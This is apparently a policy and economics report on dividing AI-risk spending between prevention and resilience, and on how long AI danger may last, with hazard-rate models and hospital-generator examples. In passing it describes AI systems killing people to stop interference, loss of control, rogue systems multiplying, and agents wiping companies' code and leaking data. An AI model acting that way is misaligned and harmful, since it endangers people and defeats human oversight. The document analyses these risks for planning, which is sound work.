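# Prevention and resilience spending on AI risk, and how long the danger is expected to last

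## What are prevention and resilience, and what would it mean for AI danger to end?

Governments, AI companies and foundations spend money to reduce the harm that advanced AI systems could do. Some of it goes to prevention, which means stopping harmful systems and failures before they occur. Some goes to resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids, computer networks and public institutions to withstand failures and recover from them. The right balance between the two may depend on whether the danger from AI will pass or societies will have to live with it.

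Take a funder with one grant to make, who worries that someone will use a new AI model to break into hospital computers and shut them down. The grant could pay specialists to test new models for this ability, so that developers keep a dangerous one from release. It could instead pay for backup servers, generators and drills, so that wards keep running on the day an attack gets through. Good tests may mean that the attack never comes. If it comes anyway, the tests are of no further use to the hospital, and the backup servers start to earn their keep. (They would help in an ordinary power cut too.)

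Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, faced something like this choice in April 2026 and at first seems to have done both. It decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model and a marked advance in cybersecurity skills, and limited access to a consortium of technology companies under the name Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair its weak points, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Withholding the model is plainly prevention. It is less clear whether the repairs count as resilience, because people who work on AI risk define the word in several incompatible ways.

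### Three layers

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sorted protection by the point at which it interrupts a disaster. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes. Response lowers the chance that one grows to global scale. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in human extinction. The researchers advise spending on all three, based on a formula for the chance that a threat gets past every layer. "Defence in depth" means relying on several independent layers so that no single failure is decisive.

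One of their worked examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus, which becomes an AI example if a model helped the group design it. Prevention then includes the developer's tests, which might have caught the model's skill in virology, and the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. Once people fall ill, the response includes disease surveillance, contact tracing and quarantine. Because an epidemic grows exponentially, a response in the first week can be far more effective than the same response in the tenth. If the disease still spreads worldwide, resilience depends on whether hospitals, food supply and government keep working, and in the worst case on whether isolated communities or people in well-stocked shelters avoid infection.

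The same paper has a second AI example, in which a system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Shelters seem much less effective here than against a virus, which reaches people by accident, because an agent that wants nobody to survive can anticipate where survivors will hide.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "resilience" very narrowly, for humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe and survive in the long run. A hospital that keeps its wards open through a cyberattack barely counts under that definition. The United Nations disaster agency, whose wording they quote in a note, applies the term to any community exposed to a hazard. This wider use fits spending on AI risk better, because a funder deciding about hospitals is mostly thinking of disasters well short of extinction. Resilience here therefore means a society's capacity to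 absorb a failure, keep essential functions going and recover. Response keeps roughly its meaning from the three layers, which is action to stop a failure already under way from growing into a catastrophe.

### Adaptation

A fourth word, adaptation, comes from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means adjusting society to the warming that happens anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. In other words, adaptation covers what else society can change once a capability exists and a certain number of people have it.

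"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes five steps by which AI can cause harm. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a dangerous way, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Measures aimed at the first two steps, such as a staged release, change the capability or who gets it. Adaptation targets the other three. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses AI to write personalised fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can hide staff names and contact details to make the attack harder to mount (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails so that fewer succeed (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that the thief sells worthless information (remedy).

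They argue for adaptation partly because control over models weakens over time. By one estimate, the computing used to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more developers become able to build such models, a policy that relies on all of them behaving well becomes harder to carry out.

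Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the *capacity* to adapt, meaning a society's ability to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. They grant that the word has other standard meanings. Under the wider meaning adopted above, adaptation and resilience overlap but are not the same. Backup power for hospitals, which they list as a remedy, is both. A law against interfering in elections, which they list under avoidance, is adaptation, but it works by discouraging the act and does little to help society absorb harm. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) also draws out some tension between recovering and adapting, since coping means preserving an existing system and adapting can mean replacing it. A hospital that restores its old software after an attack has coped, but it is as easy to attack as before.

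### The dispute over labels

The definitions matter because funders use the labels to allocate money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Because it includes "resist", the definition covers measures that make a shock less likely. The report's examples include screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which stops attacks from starting, and outside audits that flag risks before a model is deployed. Those audits are roughly the tests that the funder was weighing against the hospital's backups.

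The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit attached to the maker of ChatGPT, uses "resilience" more broadly still. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba names four areas for the initial work of its "AI resilience" programme. One is the safety of AI models themselves, including humanity's control over them, and another, "bio-resilience", is meant to help prevent engineered pandemics. Zaremba's historical parallels also mix prevention with resilience, since insulated wires stop electrical fires from starting and fire departments put them out. The foundation's website sums up the programme as technical solutions for maximising AI's benefits and minimising its risks, a description that would fit almost any spending on AI safety.

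The broad usage of "resilience" is reasonable for describing a country's overall readiness, since a country that screens DNA orders is harder to hurt. But it is nearly useless for dividing a budget, because a funder could move every dollar from hospitals to model audits and still report the same spending on resilience. It would also make it impossible to test the claim that a longer danger calls for more resilience, since nearly anything would satisfy it.

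Other papers distinguish prevention from resilience more sharply. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) defines security as preventing and detecting intrusions, and resilience as continuity and recovery after defences fail. It describes the two as competing for limited computing power, time and attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise places supply chains upstream of an incident and resilience strategies downstream.

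The rest of this report follows that distinction, using "prevention" for spending that lowers the chance of a failure and "resilience" for spending that lowers the harm once a failure happens. Where a budget has only these two categories, response counts as resilience because it also takes effect after a failure has begun, even though the surveillance network it relies on must be funded years earlier.

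| Measure | Label in the source | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Resilience (Bengio and colleagues) | Prevention |
| Outside audits before deployment | Resilience (Bengio and colleagues) | Prevention |
| Work on human control of AI models | AI resilience (Zaremba) | Prevention |
| Criminal penalties for election interference | Adaptation (Bernardi and colleagues) | Prevention |
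| Contact tracing and quarantine | Resilience (Bengio and colleagues) | Response |
| Offline backups for rebuilding computer systems | Resilience (Bengio and colleagues) | Resilience |
| Backup power for hospitals | Adaptation (Bernardi and colleagues) | Resilience |

The rule's weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as the failure. In Project Glasswing, if the failure is that a model with dangerous hacking skills gets out, then repairing software limits the damage afterwards and counts as resilience. If the failure is a successful break-in, the repairs make it less likely and count as prevention. Bernardi and colleagues advise choosing a specific use, harm or impact first and classifying the other steps in relation to it. For a budget, the sensible choice is the harmful event itself, such as a break-in, an outbreak or the loss of control over a system. By that definition, Anthropic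 paid for two kinds of prevention in April 2026 and left the hospitals' generators to others.

Some measures are hard to classify under any rule. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues for resilience to *containment*, meaning a society's ability to cope if the authorities have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure in order to stop an AI system. The harm in this case comes from the response itself. Such preparation belongs with resilience, but it also makes response more credible, since a government that cannot do without a system will hesitate to switch it off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their own boundaries "aren't crisp" and that an activity may help at several stages, though it usually helps mainly at one. Sorting measures by their main effect is therefore good enough.

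### What it would mean for the danger to end

To tell whether danger is ending or lasting, we need to measure it at a given moment, and the standard measure is the hazard rate. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines it for an AI catastrophe as the monthly probability that the catastrophe strikes, given that it has not already. Years are more convenient over decades, so here the hazard rate means the chance per year that a given kind of failure happens.

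Adding up the monthly hazards over a period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower than *H* because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. The difference is negligible when *H* is small but grows as *H* increases. Gan also uses a 75 percent chance of losing control, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This corresponds to an *H* of 1.386, or an average of nearly 0.08 a month over the 18 months in question.

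On a graph of the hazard rate over time, a temporary danger is a hump, a period of high risk that people expect to give way to low risk. A lasting danger is a line that stays well above zero with no expected end. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is Gan's.

| | Hazard rate, years 1–10 | Hazard rate afterwards | Chance of a failure within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
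|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary danger | 2% a year | 0.1% a year | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| Lasting danger | 2% a year | 2% a year | 18% | 63% | 86% |

The two rows are identical for the first ten years, so a funder in year five could have a perfect record of every failure and near miss so far and still not know which row described their situation. To tell the two apart, the funder would need a view about what causes the danger.

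The best-known view that the danger is temporary is the "time of perils", which the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) trace in *Existential Risk and Growth* to Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan, Toby Ord and others. On this view, technology has brought humanity into a dangerous period that happens only once and ends when civilisation either becomes stable or perishes. The danger ends either way, but only the first outcome counts as temporary danger here. In a December 2025 version of the paper, they give two reasons why the hazard might fall as technology advances: people invent protective technologies, and a richer society is willing to pay more for safety. In both cases the hazard falls only because somebody has paid to reduce it.

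Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step hazard and state hazard. *Step hazard* comes with each advance in capability, because a newly trained, stronger model may behave in ways that nobody foresaw. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. *State hazard* is the danger of having models of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates every month they are there. A pause in development removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. If most of the danger is step hazard, it could end when the big advances are over, or when developers have learned to make them safely. If most of it is state hazard, ending it would require making the existing models much safer or taking them out of use.

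Low risk alone does not prove that a danger has ended. Fire, one of Zaremba's examples, seldom destroys cities now because building codes, hydrants and fire crews keep the risk low, and the risk would rise again if spending on them stopped. Zaremba evidently expects the same of AI, and calls resilience "a permanent discipline". Different AI dangers may also last for different lengths of time. Attacks on hospitals might continue for as long as there are criminals with computers, while the chance of losing control over an AI system peaks and then falls, or the reverse.

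A longer danger raises the value of both prevention and resilience for the funder with one grant. In the bottom row of the invented table, the chance of a successful attack within a century is 86 percent, so the hospital is likely to need its preparations. But halving the yearly hazard from 2 percent to 1 percent would lower that chance to 63 percent. The choice may depend on how long each purchase keeps working. Testers have to start again with every new model, while a generator lasts for years, which seems to favour resilience. Yet a better method for building safe models may also last for years, and an emergency response team disbands when its funding stops. So a longer danger might favour resilience in general, which would support funding the response team, or it might only favour whatever lasts, which would support research into safe models instead.

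## How long do people expect AI danger to last, and why?

Past events cannot show how long the danger will last, because the AI systems that cause the most worry are new or do not exist yet, so people rely on theories about where the risk comes from and what might remove it. Some expect the risk to drop permanently if humanity survives the next few decades or centuries. Some economists agree that it can drop, provided that societies give up more and more for safety as they get richer. Others expect damaging incidents to keep happening. These groups disagree less than they seem to, because predictions of an end are nearly all about human extinction, while predictions of a lasting danger are mostly about accidents and crime.

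### The danger ends

Most predictions that the danger will end are versions of the "time of perils" view, which holds that risk is high now but will later fall. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) states this view in terms of existential risk, the risk of extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss. The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that people usually think risk is high because technology keeps getting more destructive. That reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising, so the predicted fall needs a separate argument.

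In a forum comment of September 2022, the researcher Carl Shulman gave seven reasons why the yearly chance of existential catastrophe might fall. EA Forum's *Time of perils*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists them all. Shulman thought it quite likely that the chance "approaches zero within a few centuries" if civilisation survives. The last column below applies the earlier distinction between prevention, response and resilience, which is not Shulman's.

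| What Shulman expects | Danger it addresses | Type of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Asteroids, volcanoes and the like | Resilience |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere | Natural and engineered disease | Prevention and response |
| Neutral countries can survive a nuclear winter | Nuclear war | Resilience |
| Small local supply chains regrow after disruption | Collapse of production | Resilience |
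| People settle in space | Disasters confined to one planet | Resilience |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | Hostile AI systems | Prevention |
| AI systems enforce treaties and other stable policies | War with weapons of mass destruction | Prevention |

Four of the seven would make disasters easier to survive but leave them about as frequent as before. So even the argument that the danger will end is partly an argument for resilience, though of a kind that no current funder can buy.

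All seven are forecasts. The one about disease is closest to something that exists, and Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation wants to strengthen protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and earlier detection of outbreaks, among other things. The one that matters most for AI is much harder to check. "Aligned" here means that a system does what the people responsible for it intend. Another forum user suggested that attacks by misaligned AI might still carry an extinction risk of 1 to 5 percent per century, even in a world with aligned AI. Shulman replied that a rogue system is dangerous today because it would have room to multiply, but that a new one would be vastly outnumbered once aligned systems had filled that room, with perhaps trillions of them for every person. This is plausible, but it requires the systems that fill the room first to be aligned and stay aligned, and governments to trust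 those systems with their weapons.

Even "a few centuries" is a long time. Toby Ord, another philosopher, put the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming hundred years at one in six. If that rate held, the chance of avoiding one would be (5/6)³, or 58 percent, over three centuries and 48 percent over four. Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach the safe state, which fits Ord's figure only if the risk falls within about three centuries. A hospital that buys a generator today would need to replace it many times before then, so for equipment buyers the danger is a lasting one even on Shulman's schedule.

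*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, describes a quicker end to the danger. It treats superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as a one-time risk. If nobody can build such a system, it will never kill anyone, and if people build it and survive the transition, that danger is over. The post quotes Talbot Page's remark that "there is only one 'trial'". A benign system with no rivals, known as a singleton, might then end the other existential risks too, if it neutralised them permanently.

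How long the danger lasts depends largely on whether the transition to superintelligence is a single event. If twenty companies and governments each train their own superintelligent system, and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance that all twenty go well is about 36 percent. A singleton, meaning one dominant system, would avoid the repeated trials, but nobody could replace it if it turned out badly. If there is only one trial, nearly all the money for this danger should go to making the first system safe, because backup servers would help little if that system went wrong.

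Governments could try a more modest route to the same end by agreeing to stop building stronger models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models what would follow, using the same step hazard and state hazard as Gan. The state hazard remains during a pause but shrinks as safety research accumulates, falling to about 36 percent of its previous level with each year of research. If everyone kept to the freeze and research continued at that pace, the hazard would fall to 13 percent of its starting level after two years and below 5 percent after three. The total hazard over an endless freeze would equal about one year at the starting level. If research stopped when the freeze began, the hazard would stay constant, and catastrophe would become almost certain in the long run.

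In this model the freeze protects only while governments enforce it, but it gives time for research that lowers the risk and stays useful if the agreement lapses. Nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers the hazard, and the baseline assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe without any pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from the same 75 percent and puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the second half of capability development, so a funder partway through would see the danger growing. Both papers add up hazard only over the "takeoff", the period of rapid AI progress, so neither gives a reason to expect low risk afterwards.

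### The danger falls while people keep paying

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define more exactly what it would mean for the danger to end. In the December 2024 version of their paper, they first suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If *X* is the cumulative hazard over the whole future, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−*X*). If *X* is infinite, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later. The danger "ends" in this sense if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite, even if it never reaches zero.

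A hazard that falls every year does not by itself show that long-term survival is possible. In one of their examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time as (1+*t*)^(−2). If technology grows as (1+*t*)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1+*t*)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but the total is infinite and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

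Nothing so far explains why the hazard should fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that hoping it will may seem naive if technology has raised the risk up to now. So they let a society choose what fraction *x* of the consumption its technology allows to keep, giving up the rest for safety. It might ban a risky production method, for example, or fund a service such as pandemic detection. The hazard is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and β is larger than α. Since α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous unless people give up more consumption.

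Suppose, for illustration, α is 1, β is 2, and technology quadruples. A society that still consumes all it can faces four times the hazard. If it consumes half of what it could, the hazard stays at its old level and consumption still doubles. If it consumes 40 percent, the hazard falls to 64 percent of its old level and consumption rises by 60 percent.

Richer societies make this choice because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, while staying alive to enjoy it matters more. A poorer society accepts the risky technology for its benefits and a richer one pays to make it safe, so the hazard rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that rises and then falls as countries get richer.

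The danger "ends" here only in a technical sense. If the society in the example went back to consuming everything, its hazard would jump to more than six times the level it had got used to. The fraction it gives up also has to keep rising towards 100 percent as technology advances. Its members choose *x* afresh at every moment, and all the protection is yearly, with none carrying over to the next year. A funder therefore cannot use the model to decide whether to buy things that last. The models in the two papers on pauses and computing power do include safety knowledge, which lasts.

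The least realistic assumption is that one planner makes the choice on everyone's behalf. The discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* records Shulman's objection that Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model treats safety policy as a collective decision by the whole world. Thorstad similarly argues that safety is a global public good, so each country bears only part of the risk and would prefer that others paid to reduce it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk from artificial general intelligence depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical questions. A planner might also act too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that developers fix the values of a very powerful AI system before anybody realises that growth is raising the risk, in which case the corrective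 spending may never come.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it is enough. The same forces apply to pollution, and most people accept that they will not work fast enough to avoid serious environmental damage, though they may prevent the most extreme warming. Safety spending can also create new dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids, for instance, would let its owners steer one towards the Earth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their revised model, in which technology drives the hazard directly, withstands an earlier criticism by Thorstad. The revision answers the objection about what causes the risk, but not the one about who decides.

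They conclude that safety should take a growing share of income. In most cases they oppose slowing technology across the board, because a society that stays at a risky level of technology accumulates risk for as long as it remains there. The model covers only existential catastrophe, so it does not imply that events people recover from, such as a fraud or a hospital shutdown, will become rare.

### The danger lasts

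Thorstad disputes the combination of very high risk now with very low risk soon, but does not predict that the danger will last. The combination would require something like a two-thousandfold drop in risk, from 20 percent a century to 0.01 percent, and the usual reasons for expecting one look too weak. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how. Greater unity among nations would help because each country would count the harm to everyone, but several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so the gain for them could be at most twentyfold. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up very little of the total risk in Ord's estimates (one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six overall). A hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth would probably have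 little trouble defeating a few colonists on Mars.

Thorstad acknowledges a large gap in the argument: it sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, so it does not address Shulman's sixth and seventh reasons. Some readers also replied that survival is evidence of lower risk. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent a century. If humanity survives five centuries, that person should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 percent to about 25 percent, even if nobody has made the world safer. If Thorstad is right and the danger is both high and long, lowering the risk in any one century is worth less than pessimists suppose, because a later catastrophe could undo the gain.

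Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, writes about a different danger. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, July 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a "persistent feature" of the environment. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in complex technological systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly coupled that there is little time to catch an error. In an accident of this type, an AI agent might misread a stock count and cancel a hospital's drug orders, and a second agent might then postpone operations because of the cancellation. Companies are putting agents into systems that were already complex, and agents act faster than people can follow.

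Jackson has evidence that such incidents occur. Agents have wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information, and in a 2026 survey of firms already using AI, the consultancy Deloitte found that only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The claim that the incidents will continue is an inference from Perrow's theory. The inference seems fair for incidents in general, but the theory gives no rate. Jackson also treats early mishaps as part of learning to use a new technology, which would suggest that some of them become rarer.

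Jackson describes four futures, from occasional small "fires" to a "firestorm" whose costs greatly exceed AI's benefits. None involves extinction. The case for spending depends on costs recurring. In an example that uses Jackson's 5 percent advantage but otherwise invented numbers, AI brings a leading country benefits of 100 a year and damage of 95. A rival that adopts AI five years later but suffers 5 percent less damage gains 9.75 a year against the leader's 5, and its total gain passes the leader's soon after year ten. If the leader's damage were 102, it would lose 2 a year while the rival gained about 3. Jackson assumes for simplicity that costs stay constant. If incidents faded after a few years, the rival might never catch up.

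Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, reach a similar conclusion about misuse. They argue in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that limiting access to powerful models gains a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Nuclear non-proliferation was costly, but it could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, and governments did not have to rebuild it every few years. With AI, each cheaper model would require stricter controls, and the next dual-use technology would require more. They fear this would lead to a "permanent expansion of government powers". They would rather spend on bug bounties, help for under-defended hospitals and schools, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

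Kapoor and Narayanan reject prevention at the level of the model. They call the measures they recommend resilience, but if the failure is a break-in or an outbreak, most of these measures are prevention, applied closer to the target. Their main evidence is the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites until better software, testing and patching caught up. That history fits a danger that rises with each new tool and then settles at a lower level, while defenders have to keep working. Any estimate of how quickly defenders will catch up this time is a forecast, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition.

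On extinction, Kapoor and Narayanan are closer to the people they disagree with than one might expect. Their earlier Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the matter. This is much like the idea of a single trial, except that Kapoor and Narayanan expect a reassuring answer. The essay therefore recommends building defences against misuse, which they expect to give some protection against misaligned systems as well.

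The "permanent discipline" Zaremba calls for is closer to the economists' picture than to Jackson's. Electricity, like fire, became much less dangerous, but the safety work never stopped. After Thomas Edison's first power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, workers and bystanders died of electric shocks, and some cities debated giving up electricity. Testing bodies and a national electrical code then made it safe enough for children to use a light switch. Zaremba thinks institutions have years to do this for AI, where they had decades for electricity, but offers no evidence that they can move so fast.

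A funder could reasonably believe most of these claims at once, because they are about different hazard rates. Of Shulman's seven developments, only those involving AI seem likely to do much about criminals who attack hospitals, and only if the hospitals can afford AI systems to defend themselves. Evidence about ordinary incidents will also arrive sooner, because insurers and regulators can count them and may know within some years whether the damage per AI system in use is falling. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so decades without one will be weaker evidence of how large that risk was.

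## Why does a longer danger make lasting protection worth more?

A hospital pays for a generator mainly once, and is safer every year until the machine wears out or attacks on hospitals stop. The generator's value today is the total benefit over all those years, so a longer danger makes it worth more by adding years of benefit. The length of the danger matters a great deal for things that wear out slowly and very little for things that wear out fast.

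### Adding up the years

Let *B* be the expected loss that a protection avoids in its first year. Suppose attacks hit a hospital at a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, each attack does $50 million of damage, and a generator would halve the damage. Then *B* is 2 percent of $25 million, or $500,000. *B* includes the hazard rate but not how long the danger lasts. A higher hazard rate therefore raises the value of every protection against the danger in proportion.

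Later years count for less than the first, for three reasons. Money that arrives later is worth less today, at a discount rate *r*, here 3 percent a year. The generator depreciates, losing a share *d* of its usefulness each year. And each year there is a chance *h*, which is not the same as the hazard rate, that attacks stop being a threat for good. If *h* is 20 percent, the danger lasts five years on average.

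Take a generator that depreciates at 2 percent a year in a danger that ends at 20 percent a year. Its benefit in the second year is *B* × 0.98 × 0.80 ÷ 1.03, or 0.76*B*. In the third year it is 0.58*B*, and all the years together come to about 4.2*B*. If the danger never ends, the 0.80 drops out, each year is worth 95 percent of the one before, and the sum is 20.6*B*. The formula is simpler if time runs continuously. The benefit after *t* years is then *B* × e^(−(*r* + *d* + *h*)*t*), and the total over all years is

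*B* / (*r* + *d* + *h*)

This gives 4*B* for the danger that ends and 20*B* for the one that does not.

Yearly protection, such as staff who watch the hospital's network at night, needs no such sum because nothing carries over from one year to the next. It is worth *B* for each year the hospital buys it, and if the danger ends, the hospital stops paying. Night staff therefore give the same value per dollar in a five-year danger as in a fifty-year one.

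| Protection | Danger ends at 20% a year | Danger ends at 5% a year | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting, depreciates 2% a year | 4.0*B* | 10.0*B* | 20.0*B* |
| Lasting, depreciates 10% a year | 3.0*B* | 5.6*B* | 7.7*B* |
| Lasting, depreciates 30% a year | 1.9*B* | 2.6*B* | 3.0*B* |
| Yearly, for each year paid | 1.0*B* | 1.0*B* | 1.0*B* |

The value in the right column is 1 + *h*/(*r* + *d*) times the value in the left. That factor is five for the generator but only 1.6 for something that depreciates at 30 percent, because most of it is gone after a few years however long the danger lasts.

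The expected length of the danger can also change which protection the hospital should choose. Suppose the generator costs $1 million and a hired team could give equal protection for $100,000 a year. Owning the generator costs its price times (*r* + *d* + *h*) a year, which is $250,000 if the danger ends at a rate of 20 percent a year and $50,000 if it never ends. The hospital should therefore hire the team if it expects the danger to pass soon and buy the generator if it does not. If the generator depreciated at 30 percent a year, owning it would cost at least $330,000 a year, and hiring the team would be cheaper in both cases.

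A longer danger raises the value of lasting protection less for impatient buyers. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average, against roughly 5 percent in models of whole economies. At 33 percent, the slow-wearing generator is worth 1.8*B* if the danger ends at a rate of 20 percent a year and 2.9*B* if it never ends. A manager who discounts this steeply would underrate lasting protection even if fully convinced that the attacks will never end.

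A danger may also end on a fixed date instead of having some chance of ending each year. In the baseline of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety knowledge never wears out and the danger ends with the 18-month takeoff. Research therefore protects more of the takeoff the earlier it is done. This is one reason why, in the model, it is better to give safety research a larger share of computing power early on, and customers a smaller one. At the baseline budget, this front-loading cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the danger never ended, there would be less reason to hurry, because a purchase made next year would protect for as long as one made today, though it would give no protection in the meantime.

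### Durable and yearly spending

Prevention and resilience can each be lasting or yearly, which gives four kinds of spending.

| | Prevention | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting protection | A training method that stops models from helping hackers | Generators and offline backups that keep hospital wards open |
| Yearly protection | Specialists who test each new model for hacking skills | An emergency team that restores hospital systems after an attack |

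The formula is the same for protections that work before a failure and those that work after it. If a training method and a generator depreciate at the same rate, a longer danger raises the value of both by the same factor. It does not raise the value of a dollar spent on testers or an emergency team. So a funder who moves money from testers to an emergency team because the danger is expected to last has bought more resilience but no more durability. Moving the money to research on training methods would follow the formula better, and would keep all of it in prevention.

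A longer danger justifies more spending on resilience only with a further premise, for example that resilience wears out more slowly than prevention. Generators probably outlast most methods for controlling AI models, which may stop working on the next models. But offline backups also go out of date, and some prevention lasts a very long time. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, contrasts a law restricting AI computing power, which a new government might overturn after five years, with a shield in space that could protect the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. Both are prevention. If the law has a 20 percent chance of repeal each year, it is worth 2.3*B* if the danger ends at a rate of 20 percent a year and 4.3*B* if the danger never ends. The only way to settle how fast each kind of protection wears out is to measure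 it.

### Failures that leave nobody to protect

The need for a generator can end because the attacks stop, but also because of a terminal failure, such as human extinction, that leaves no patients to treat. The yearly chance of terminal failure is therefore added to *h* in the denominator. If that chance is 10 percent, the generator that was worth 20*B* in an endless danger is worth *B*/(0.03 + 0.02 + 0.10), or 6.7*B*, the same as if the attacks had a 10 percent chance of stopping each year. Someone who expects terminal risk to stay that high forever therefore has a short horizon for buying generators, even if they describe the danger as lasting.

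The generator's value depends heavily on the size of the terminal risk. Ord's estimate of one in six over a century is about 0.18 percent a year, which would lower the value only from 20*B* to 19.3*B*. Someone who accepts that estimate can ignore extinction when buying hospital equipment, but not when thinking about the next thousand years.

Growiec and Prettner derive the effect from a model of how people value the future. Each person faces a constant chance of dying, *m*, and humanity faces a constant chance of extinction, *M*. A purely selfish person discounts for both, since either would stop them enjoying what they had saved. A person who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts less, because births make up for deaths. If births exactly replace deaths, *m* cancels out and the discount rate is *M*. Births cannot offset *M*, because extinction would kill the descendants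 too.

Growiec and Prettner draw a paradox from this: people who come to believe extinction is more likely become less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for people who believe a particular measure will lower the risk. This exception is broad, since anyone paying for extinction prevention presumably thinks it might work. The paradox applies fully to generators but much less to research on keeping AI under control.

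Successful research of that kind also makes other protection worth more. If it cuts the yearly terminal risk from 10 to 5 percent, the value of every generator in the country rises from 6.7*B* to 10*B*, but a generator doesn't raise the value of the research in a comparable way.

The two dangers can also last for different lengths of time. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, there is a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI within 18 months. If this terminal risk then vanished but criminals went on attacking hospitals forever, the generator would be worth about 0.8*B* during the 18 months and 4.6*B* afterwards, or 5.4*B* in all. If the terminal risk instead continued forever at its average rate from those 18 months, the generator would be worth about 1.0*B*.

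### Effects that last a century and effects that last longer

Philosophers reached a similar result by asking how much protecting humanity itself is worth. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In it, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *q*, and extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20 percent and nearly a thousand centuries' worth at 0.1 percent.

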